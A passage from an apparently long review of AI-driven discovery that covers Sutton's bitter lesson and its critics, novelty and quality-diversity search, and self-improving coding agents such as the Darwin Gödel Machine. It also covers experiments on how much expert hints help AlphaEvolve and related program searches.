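It is also unclear whether recorded human games count as built-in knowledge. AlphaStar learned from the replays with general methods, and nobody wrote StarCraft strategies into it by hand. In his essay, Sutton counts deep learning on "huge training sets" among the successes of speech recognition.

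### What the critics say

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within days that Sutton had left out most of the human work. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training procedure and assemble the labelled data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say such systems succeed without human knowledge, when that knowledge has only moved elsewhere. He wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, computing and energy. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had.

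AlphaGo Zero gives his argument some support. Each of the two changes to the network design added about 600 Elo points, while AlphaGo Zero finished only 327 points ahead of the version that used human games and handcrafted features. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but the engineers' choices seem to have mattered at least as much as removing the human examples. People also wrote the learning rule, although researchers have since used automated search to find such rules. But AlphaZero ignored the symmetries of the Go board with no visible loss, so some knowledge that looks essential can be left out.

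Sutton accepts that modern vision systems build in convolution (the design feature Brooks has in mind) and "certain kinds of invariances". So the two disagree more about how much to build in than about whether to build anything in. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests a useful test, which is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but adds that it isn't at all obvious how to achieve this.

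In a reply to Sutton, den Hengst agrees that general methods are the way forward, but defends task-specific ones as a "telescope into the future" that shows early what will later be possible. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for which class of problems this holds.

Game-playing systems could probably do without human examples partly because their results could be evaluated so well. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI research?*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed that mostly sides with Brooks and another critic, Katherine Bailey, points out that the measure of success sometimes matches the real goal, as in speech recognition, and sometimes doesn't. In Go they match exactly, and scoring a game takes almost no time or computing power. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9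 million games had been a one-day laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. To my knowledge, no experimental science can provide that many exact scores, so the case for doing without human examples is weaker there.

### Sutton and his critics on language models

Language models follow only half of Sutton's lesson, because they use general methods and vast computation but start by imitating human text, much as AlphaGo started by imitating human moves. Sutton considers them a dead end. The host's summary of his case, published with the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), is that the models can't learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture however large they get, and that architecture will make a special training phase unnecessary.

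Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the interview, replied a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He accepts several of Sutton's criticisms but argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. AlphaStar supports Patel's argument, since it needed both to reach its final strength. AlphaGo Zero shows that imitation can become unnecessary, but only for a game in which random play already produces something to learn from.

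Sutton's objection to language models is narrower when the subject is scientific discovery. He says discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A model that only generates text lacks evaluation, so it can't identify which of its new ideas are good. He credits AlphaZero, the mathematical proof system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery because they can check their results. His three requirements correspond closely to the proposer, evaluator and archive of the discovery loop. By his standard, a system like AlphaEvolve should qualify too, even though its proposer learned from human writing.

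Rich Sutton still wants AI to learn without starting from human examples. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. At a conference in China in July 2026, he presented the design Oak Lab is based on, in which the agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he acknowledged that nobody can build it yet and said that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

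## How does open-ended search find what direct search misses?

In Go, the result of a finished game is a reliable guide to good play, but on many other problems the score rewards steps that lead away from the best solution. A search that always builds on its highest-scoring candidates then gets stuck. Open-ended search also keeps low-scoring candidates that are new or different. On small problems, this can succeed almost every time where direct search almost always fails. In larger spaces, novelty seems to help mainly when the search can also judge well which new candidates are worth developing.

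### When the score misleads

A problem is deceptive if raising the score leads a search away from the best solution. AlphaStar's developers described one example, in which an agent loses more games when it first tries aircraft. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built a simpler deceptive problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

In one experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze, and an evolutionary algorithm alters the network. Normally, a network scores higher the closer its robot is to the exit when time runs out. In the harder of the two mazes, some dead ends lie close to the exit, while the correct route first leads away from it. Networks that steer the robot into one of these dead ends score well and produce most of the offspring. Offspring that steer it back out score worse and die out.

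Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit. It scores each robot by how far its final position is from the final positions of other robots:

ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the robot's final position, d is a measure of distance, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, but suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, has a novelty of 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours at distances 20, 25 and 30, has a novelty of 25 and gets more offspring, even if it is farther from the exit.

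Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on the hard maze. Novelty search found the exit in 39 runs, the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3, and a search that picked parents at random found it in 4. Rewarding closeness therefore worked no better than picking parents at random.

Novelty search works here because a robot can't keep finishing in new places without learning to steer around walls and follow corridors. Once the robots have reached all the easy places, the only new ones left are harder to reach, including the exit.

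However, the method still contains human knowledge. Lehman and Stanley decided to compare robots by where they finished. If they had compared wheel speeds, robots could have kept counting as novel without leaving the first corridor. The maze was also small and closed. When they opened its outer wall, so that robots could find new places by wandering off, novelty search lost most of its advantage.

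### The best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, reintroduces the score but limits its role in the search. It works in four steps.

1. People choose a few features that describe how a candidate behaves and divide the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid.
2. The search generates some random candidates and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
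3. It picks an occupied cell at random, modifies the candidate there, and tests the result.
4. The new candidate takes the cell that matches its own behaviour if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.

Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the company's profile of its own researchers, illustrates this family of methods with restaurants. An ordinary search for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the one with the highest rating, while a "quality-diversity" search might return the highest-rated restaurant at each price in each neighbourhood.

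Each candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a high score in one part of the grid can't eliminate candidates elsewhere. If the grid divided the maze by the robots' final positions, a robot in a dead end could never displace one in the corridor that leads away from the exit.

The grid also limits the method. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and ten features make ten billion, far more than any search could fill. People therefore have to pick the few features that matter. This choice is an expert seed, but it spreads the search along the chosen features instead of directing it toward one answer.

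### Stepping stones and the objection to them

Stanley has since generalized from the maze result. He argues that the stepping stones to an important discovery often don't resemble it, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress will discard them. He now leads a team at Lila Sciences, which runs automated laboratories.

Stanley's favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website that he and his students built in 2007. Visitors pick an image from a set, and the software produces several altered versions to choose from next. He once picked an image that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had become a racing car. Someone who set out to make a car would have had little reason to pick the face.

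Lila Sciences gives a second example from the laboratory. Thomas Sheppard, now on Stanley's team, once interned at a company that made synthetic diamonds and used machine learning to improve its recipes. The company was supposed to throw out one odd batch as low quality, but Sheppard kept analysing it, and the rejected samples turned out to be the ones the company needed.

These stories show that such stepping stones exist, but not how common they are. Lila Sciences has a commercial interest in the method and doesn't say how many strange pictures or rejected diamonds led nowhere. In both cases, a person noticed that the odd result was promising, which is a kind of test. Stanley isn't defending novelty alone either, since his definition of open-endedness requires discoveries that are "interesting".

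Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, object to searches guided only by diversity because the space of possible hypotheses is enormous and some regions are much more likely than others to contain a discovery. A maze has a limited number of places where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps finding new ones will probably reach the exit. But there are about 10^26 possible protein chains of just 20 amino acids, so a search that rewarded only difference could spend its whole budget testing new chains without finding a useful one.

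### Idea collapse and a remedy

Searches that use language models more often have the opposite problem of narrowing to a few kinds of idea, called idea collapse or diversity collapse. This can also happen among automated researchers working in parallel. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to repeated selection.

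Their simplified model leaves out new candidates and looks only at survival. After n rounds of selection, a candidate with error h makes up a share of the population proportional to

exp(−nβh)

where β is the strength of selection. Suppose two equally common candidates have errors that differ by 0.1, and β is 10. After one round the better candidate is 2.7 times as common as the other. After ten rounds it is about 22,000 times as common. A modest preference, applied again and again, therefore eliminates alternatives that were almost as good. This is a serious loss if the score is only a rough prediction of a later laboratory test.

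The EvoDiverse system runs two populations side by side. Selection is strong in the "cold" population, which refines its best candidates, and weaker in the "hot" one, which keeps more variety. In the search for molecules, the hot population's prompt asks the language model for new structures, while the cold population's prompt asks it to improve known ones.

Simply copying candidates between the populations would defeat the purpose. The cold population would discard most newcomers at once, and strong candidates from the cold population would take over the hot one. Seeded search and open exploration run into the same trouble when they share an archive. EvoDiverse therefore swaps one candidate for another, and it always accepts the swap if the hot candidate is the better of the two. Otherwise it accepts with probability

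exp[−ξ (β_cold − β_hot)(h_hot − h_cold)]

For example, if ξ(β_cold − β_hot) is 5 and the hot candidate's error is 0.2 higher, the system accepts the swap 37% of the time. It adjusts ξ during the run to keep the acceptance rate at roughly 30–50%.

Wang and colleagues compared EvoDiverse with three alternatives on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Each method could test 1,000 programs.

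| Method | Best sum of radii | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations that often exchange candidates | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The isolated populations were almost as diverse as EvoDiverse's but got the worst result, so diversity alone didn't help. The improvement seems to have come from passing candidates from the population that explored to the one that refined. Still, all four results are well below the 2.635 that AlphaEvolve had already reached, although AlphaEvolve used different models and a different budget.

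The results on molecules were mixed. The task was to find molecules that a predictive model rated as active against two proteins, JNK3 and GSK3β. On JNK3, EvoDiverse finished with about 90 distinct candidates, compared with about 50 for a standard evolutionary search, and its best ten averaged a score of 0.74, compared with 0.66. On GSK3β, the two methods tied at 0.82, and two isolated populations scored higher, at 0.85. Making the language model's output more random, the simplest way to get variety, gave the lowest scores on both proteins.

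On a set of equation-discovery problems, the best accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.41 in physics and from 0.10 to 0.21 in biology, although diversity increased only slightly. Wang and colleagues note that dividing a fixed budget leaves fewer trials for each population. They checked their candidates only by computation, so they have not tested whether the extra variety helps in a laboratory.

### Models that stay novel without improving

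A larger experiment casts doubt on whether more novelty is enough to improve language-model searches. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the same eight tasks, including planning routes, discovering equations, improving prompts and packing items into bins. Each model produced ten candidates per round for 30 rounds on each task, and the researchers ran everything twice, for a total of 72,000 candidates. They measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier one.

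A model's average novelty did not predict how good its final results were. How often it improved on the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability to solve the task without search. This is not very surprising, because a search that improves more often will usually end with a better result.

Two models illustrate the pattern in a search for a short route through 60 cities. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B did about equally well without search, and their searches started from the same routes. Gemini gradually concentrated on similar routes and kept shortening them, while Mistral kept proposing very different routes and made little progress.

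Greater novelty made an improvement more likely when the candidates in a round were close together, but it mostly didn't help when they were already scattered. The models that searched well reliably made small improvements to good candidates, and an unusual idea could be useful in that setting.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested this by replacing some of a good refiner's candidates during the search with those of a second model. The second model solved the tasks about equally well without search but was worse at improving existing candidates. As the replaced share grew, results on routes and bin packing got steadily worse, while the effect on prompts was weaker and less consistent. They acknowledge that the two models may also have differed in other ways.

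These results are compatible with the maze experiment, because the harness gave novel candidates little chance to lead to better ones. It chose every parent from the top fifth of the population by score and dropped the lowest scorers when the population was full, so an original candidate that scored badly could never become a stepping stone. The researchers also didn't pick the tasks for being deceptive, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are well behind the current ones. The experiment does show that a proposer's variety isn't enough when the harness selects only by score. EvoDiverse's hot population is one way to keep unusual candidates until the search can improve them.

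### Rewarding surprise

A search can also reward surprise, which is more informative than difference. AutoDiscovery, a system built by Agarwal and colleagues, receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and an experiment that the data can support, then writes and runs the analysis. The search rewards hypotheses whose results change the model's belief in them, so even an unusual hypothesis gets no reward if the result matches the model's prediction.

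To measure the change, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose it asks ten times each way, and the model answers "true" eight times before seeing the results and once after. AutoDiscovery turns the answers into two probability distributions over θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis:

- before the test, Beta(1 + 8, 1 + 2) = Beta(9, 3), with an average of 0.75
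- after the test, Beta(9 + 1, 3 + 9) = Beta(10, 12), with an average of 0.45

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions, in the sense of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ p_after(θ) ln[p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

Here D is about 2.4. If the model had answered "true" all ten times after the test, its average belief would have risen to 0.86 and D would have been only about 0.6. AutoDiscovery also requires the average to cross 0.5, so the first result counts as a surprise and the second doesn't. In the original version, the search received a reward of 1 for any surprise and 0 otherwise.

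The calculation is needed because the model is bad at weighing new evidence against its existing beliefs. In one test, its average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues then gave it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against. When they simply asked again, the average fell to 0.51, as if the model had held no earlier belief. Combining the two sets of answers with the formula gave 0.74.

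AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to look ahead, to choose which line of inquiry to continue. It favours branches that have produced many surprises and adds a bonus for those it has seldom visited. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. However, when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, a greedy search that always followed the most rewarding branch did equally well. They suspect that the newer model repeated itself less. If so, better models may need less help from the search method to explore.

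Scientists may already know a finding that is surprising to a language model, so Agarwal and colleagues asked people with advanced degrees in science, engineering or mathematics to judge the hypotheses. Of the hypotheses that were surprising to the model, 67% also surprised these judges. The figure was only 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model itself called surprising. The judges often knew little about the particular dataset, so the test doesn't establish that the findings were new to specialists.

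Surprising findings are also more likely than expected ones to be flukes. If a system tested 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, it would get about 25 positive results by chance, and a search that rewards unexpected results would tend to select them. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model rated likely before seeing the data and no longer rated likely afterward. These findings can be wrong too, because a small dataset can fail to support a true hypothesis. Both kinds of finding need testing on new data.

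In February 2026 the researchers replaced the divergence with the change in average belief, which is 0.30 in the example. They also made the reward continuous, so results close to the threshold still give the search some information. The revised system also accepts starting experiments from researchers, so a search designed to choose its own questions can now begin with an expert seed.

### Keeping track of what is left to try

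A research agent may also explore too little because it loses track of what it hasn't tried. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted an agent's failures on two sets of simulated science problems. The most common failure on the enzyme reaction problems was exploring too narrow a range of hypotheses, while on the problems with altered physical laws it was making claims that the agent's own data didn't support. In both sets, about a quarter of the failures came from keeping a belief after recognising evidence against it.

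The proposed remedy, EpiCompass, records each hypothesis in a tree, along with the evidence for and against it and the questions it leaves open. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the language model proposes four and picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. With the same limit on experiments, the largest accuracy gains over the best rival method across three language models were 21% on the enzyme problems and 20% on the physical laws. Some of the gain probably came from better use of evidence rather than wider exploration, since EpiCompass also reduced unsupported claims.

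### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, applies the stepping-stone idea to self-improvement. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Practical AI systems can't produce such proofs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues test each new version on programming tasks instead. Unlike a proof, a test can mislead, so the harness also keeps an archive of earlier versions, each of which has some chance of becoming the parent of a new version.

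The researchers deliberately kept their hand-built first agent simple. Its editing tool, for example, could only show or replace a whole file. Later versions could view selected lines and replace specific pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. These features are useful, but engineers had already built similar ones into other coding agents, and the first agent was basic enough to leave plenty of room for improvement when scores on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

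Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the system in two reduced versions, removing one of its two main ideas each time. In one version, the original agent made every modification instead of letting improved agents make them. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other version had no archive, and each new agent modified the most recent version that could still edit code, so one bad change made all later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, the second benchmark.

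The comparison with a search that has no archive doesn't separate the benefit of unusual stepping stones from the benefit of being able to undo mistakes, which weakens it as evidence for stepping stones. Without an archive, the search must continue from its latest version, however bad, and can't return to its best one. A search that always modified the best version so far would be a fairer comparison, but the experiment did not include one.

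The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench offers some more direct evidence. Its ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants eventually beat every earlier agent. A search that built only on its best version would have abandoned that line. However, many scores came from only 60 tasks, and with so few tasks, chance typically moves a score near 40% by about six percentage points. Some of these dips may therefore not have been real.

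Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate progress. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but not the best commercial agents. One run of the search took about two weeks.

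### Does the improved agent work elsewhere?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the evolved agents with language models and benchmarks that had played no part in their search.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Language model in the test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
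| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Not the one changed in this test | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Not the one changed in this test | 20.0% | 24.5% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent did no better than it had with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the evolved agent solved three times as many tasks as the original. This suggests that poor tools had limited the newer model's performance, and that the evolved tools help more than one model.

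The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files in a large project, while a Polyglot task mostly involves writing one file from scratch, so agents may have needed a wider range of abilities to do well on SWE-bench. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. These results are encouraging, but all of the tests involve programming, which is also the skill an agent uses to modify itself.

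### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents mainly by their own scores, although a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to correct this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its search as guided by clade-level metaproductivity, a measure that evaluates an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This comes close to quantifying an agent's value as a stepping stone. But a new agent has no descendants yet, so the search has to devote some of its budget to unproven branches before the measure is informative.

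Live-SWE-Agent, another successor, changes its tools while it works on a task, instead of waiting for a separate round of self-modification.

Better programming can help the Darwin Gödel Machine modify itself, but getting better at writing essays or analysing medical images would not help an agent in this way. Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent address this limit by letting the search improve the modification procedure directly. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits these systems with gains across several domains and calls them fully open-ended. That description is generous, because a search that can rewrite its own methods still needs a test of whether the changes help.

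## How much does expert advice speed up AI-driven program search?

Mathematicians who have used AlphaEvolve report that a good hint almost always improves its results. The time a hint saves is harder to estimate, because researchers seldom run the same search with and without it until both reach the same result. They usually compare the results each search reaches with similar effort. In those comparisons, some hints have improved the results a lot and others have made them worse.

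### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, including some that mathematicians had already solved. In most cases it matched the best known result, and in several it found a better one. An earlier AlphaEvolve paper covered more than fifty open problems, some of which are also among the 67. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for about a fifth of the problems in that earlier paper.

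Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average. The user has to write the evaluator and the prompt, but can leave the choice of optimisation method to AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues expect that setting up a traditional computer search without prior knowledge or code would typically take much longer, but they did not time anyone doing it.

On some problems, AlphaEvolve matched or beat published results without hints. When placing fewer than 50 electrons on a sphere to minimize their total energy, it matched the published results within the first hour. It also searched for a probability distribution that maximizes the chance that twice one random draw exceeds the sum of three others. The best published probability had stood at 0.367 for about six months, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 within a few hours, although two mathematicians later reached 0.4007. It got stuck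 on other problems. In one that compares the sums and differences of integers, it had reached only about 1.21 after a few hours, while a known construction gives 1.27.

According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They add that it tries to "squeeze the most out of the advice" while keeping its gist. Such a search will benefit from good advice but will also tend to stay close to it.

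### One hint from start to finish

The Erdős discrepancy problem shows both effects. The goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s with low discrepancy. For any step d, one can add up the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. The discrepancy is the largest absolute value among these sums. The longest possible sequence has 11 terms if the discrepancy may not exceed 1, and 1,160 terms if it may not exceed 2.

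Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence with discrepancy 2. The score was the number of terms before the first violation, plus a fraction based on how many steps failed at the next term. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed.

In a new experiment, the researchers advised AlphaEvolve to try a sequence that was multiplicative or approximately so. In a multiplicative sequence, the term at position n × m is the product of the terms at n and m whenever n and m have no common factor greater than 1. For example, the sixth term is the second times the third. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same time.

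The advice probably helped because it makes the problem much smaller. Searching for 344 unrelated terms requires choosing 344 signs, but in a multiplicative sequence of that length, the signs at 86 positions (the primes and their powers) determine all the others. The multiplicative rule also connects the different steps. If it held for every pair of numbers, the terms at positions 3, 6 and 9 would be the first three terms multiplied by the third term, so a sequence balanced at step 1 would be balanced at every step.

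However, the longest strictly multiplicative sequence with discrepancy 2 has only 344 terms. AlphaEvolve could exceed that length because the advice also allowed approximately multiplicative sequences. Stricter advice would have ruled out the longest sequences, and even the looser advice led to a result only a third as long as the optimum. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that different advice, such as using a program that solves logical constraints, might have worked better, but they ran out of time to try it.

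The hint nearly doubled the length, but we can't calculate the speedup because the paper does not report when the second search passed 200 terms. It also describes only one experiment of each kind, and AlphaEvolve's results vary from run to run.

### Targets, code and published constructions

A hint can help even if it doesn't suggest a method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find a small one. In a plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out roughly q log q of them. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the search, telling AlphaEvolve only that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about eleven times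 q log q, ignoring constant factors.

They call the size of this effect curious. The target may have led the language model to recall a published construction, or it may have kept the search from refining a kind of set that could never reach it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Other problems required more help. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6}, for example, covers 1 to 6. A set's score is its size squared, divided by n, and lower is better. This example scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The published record, with 128 integers, was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat it without expert advice, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it working code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets.

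Hints helped less with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where mathematicians have proved that the best constant is about 1.5675. When AlphaEvolve searched for a general pattern, it quickly reached 1.5 and stopped improving. Hints from a published construction raised this to about 1.533, but the new sequences were essentially variations on the hints.

Extra running time can sometimes replace a hint. On a second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, a quick AlphaEvolve experiment reached 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. Georgiev and colleagues saw this result and ran their experiment for longer. Within a few hours AlphaEvolve had also found that gradient-based methods worked well, and it eventually reached 0.961. A hint about gradients at the start would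 probably have saved only those few hours.

### When less information worked better

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues looked for the best object of one particular size. In what they call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must instead write a program that works for any size n. The evaluator runs the program on many values of n and averages the scores, which favours a general rule over a collection of special cases.

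In this mode, AlphaEvolve generalised better when the researchers gave it less data. They showed it the best earlier solutions only for small n, which they suggest encouraged more fundamental ideas. With many solved cases to copy, AlphaEvolve may be less likely to find the rule behind them.

One of their examples is a famous textbook puzzle about how far a stack of n identical blocks can extend past the edge of a table. The answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n block widths. They disguised the puzzle as an unexplained scoring function, and AlphaEvolve found the right form of the answer in one or two rounds. This is weak evidence for the value of limited data, because the language model may have recognised the puzzle.

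A hint about method can still be important in generalizer mode. Another problem is to overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. For fixed values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction by the mathematician Uri Keich in one to two hours without hints. Its general programs did worse than Keich's construction for large n until the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point. AlphaEvolve then adapted the construction, which requires n to be a power of two, to other values of n.

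Human ideas can also hinder the search by restricting it. On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues made the evaluator apply a fixed list of simple transformations to every function AlphaEvolve proposed. They report that this made the search much more restricted and that it did not do well, which they attribute to their inexperience.

### Is it the advice or the search method?

A seeded search may do well because of its seed or because of the procedure that evolves the programs. Gideoni and colleagues tested the procedure by comparing it with the two simple methods described earlier. The first, independent sampling, generates up to 2,000 programs with a language model and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs, then gives the model three random ones that ran successfully and generates 20 more, repeating this for ten generations before starting again. Neither method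 uses scores to choose which programs to give the model.

| Task | Rival system | Limit | Independent sampling matched or beat the rival | Showing random earlier programs matched or beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Programming-contest heuristics | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours per competition | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

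In a fourth domain, the systems designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several calls to a language model. ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did about equally well, and both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to noisy tests, which led the searches to pick procedures that had scored well by luck.

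Other evidence also suggests that elaborate search methods add little. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which none of 30 fixed search procedures, given equal budgets, reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

But the simple methods don't always match AlphaEvolve. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we can't tell from this result which of its advantages mattered.

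Expert advice can also help one system and harm another. ShinkaEvolve had benefited from its expert prompt for packing 26 circles into a square, so Gideoni and colleagues gave the same prompt to the simple methods. The score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for the method that shows the model earlier programs. These losses are small, but AlphaEvolve's record on this problem beat the previous one by only about 0.002.

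The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after watching the system's mistakes. A warning against an error helps a system that often makes it, but may only distract one that mostly makes other errors. Independent sampling did benefit from a different seed, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any choice of circle centres. Given this function, it found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve with 1,000 samples.

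The choice of search space had a more consistent effect. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped improving at 2.514, because good packings need circles with radii of up to about 0.13.

Their reformulation of the Fourier inequality had the opposite effect. They raised the number of adjustable coefficients from four to eight and rescaled the polynomials to make the calculation more stable, which lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for every method they ran.

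Mathematicians had already reached 0.3283 with a different family of polynomials, so the 0.3523 that AlphaEvolve first improved on was not the best known bound. When Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search that family, it reached 0.3216, which did not beat the 0.3102 that mathematicians had reached in unpublished work. On this problem, the bound depended heavily on the choice of polynomials, with no visible effect from the choice of search method.

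### Charging a quantum battery with and without a seed

*Large Language Model Based Agent for Automated Discovery in Computational Physics* (Lin, Liu and Yan, 2026) compared a seeded search with an unseeded one on the same problem. Its system, PhyNex, asks a language model for a starting program and changes one component at a time, keeping a change only if the score rises. Several searches run in parallel and share lessons about programs that crashed.

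The problem concerns a simulated quantum battery made of 16 two-level quantum systems coupled to a cavity containing photons. Strong coupling makes the system chaotic, and standard charging methods then leave less than 30% of the energy extractable. A controller can recover more by adjusting the coupling at 28 moments during charging. PhyNex writes a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which then trains a controller in the simulator.

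For the seeded search, the researchers named Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as a starting point but gave no implementation details. The human-designed method uses the same algorithm. The unseeded searches received only the task description. The scores measure how much energy can be extracted per two-level system.

| Method | After 80,000 training steps | After 480,000 training steps |
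|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 0.7302 | 0.8183 |
| PhyNex without a seed, average of three searches | 0.7733 ± 0.0222 | 0.8221 ± 0.0138 |
| PhyNex with a seed, one search | 0.7870 | 0.8124 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge improves sample efficiency, while open exploration finds a wider range of solutions and performs robustly over long training. In the table, the seeded search leads at 80,000 steps and trails at 480,000, which fits their conclusion. But they ran only one seeded search and call its result preliminary. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation among the unseeded searches, so a second seeded search could easily reverse either one.

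The training steps also count only how long a controller practised after PhyNex had written the learning algorithm, not how long PhyNex took to find that algorithm. A slow search can still find an algorithm that learns quickly. Lin and colleagues report that PhyNex found its solutions within 12 hours and for about $5, but they don't compare how long the seeded and unseeded searches took. PhyNex also chose its programs by their scores at 80,000 steps, so it didn't select for the scores they reached later.

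The seeded search kept Soft Actor-Critic, changed how it reuses past experience, and added a penalty for abrupt changes in the coupling. The unseeded searches produced several distinct strategies. One of the best strategies was to estimate the whole range of possible outcomes and train the controller to do well in the less favourable ones. This difference suggests that the seed kept the search within one family of algorithms, which would be unsurprising in a system that makes only small changes. However, the three unseeded searches had more chances to produce different strategies than the single seeded search did.

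### Letting the agent choose how to search

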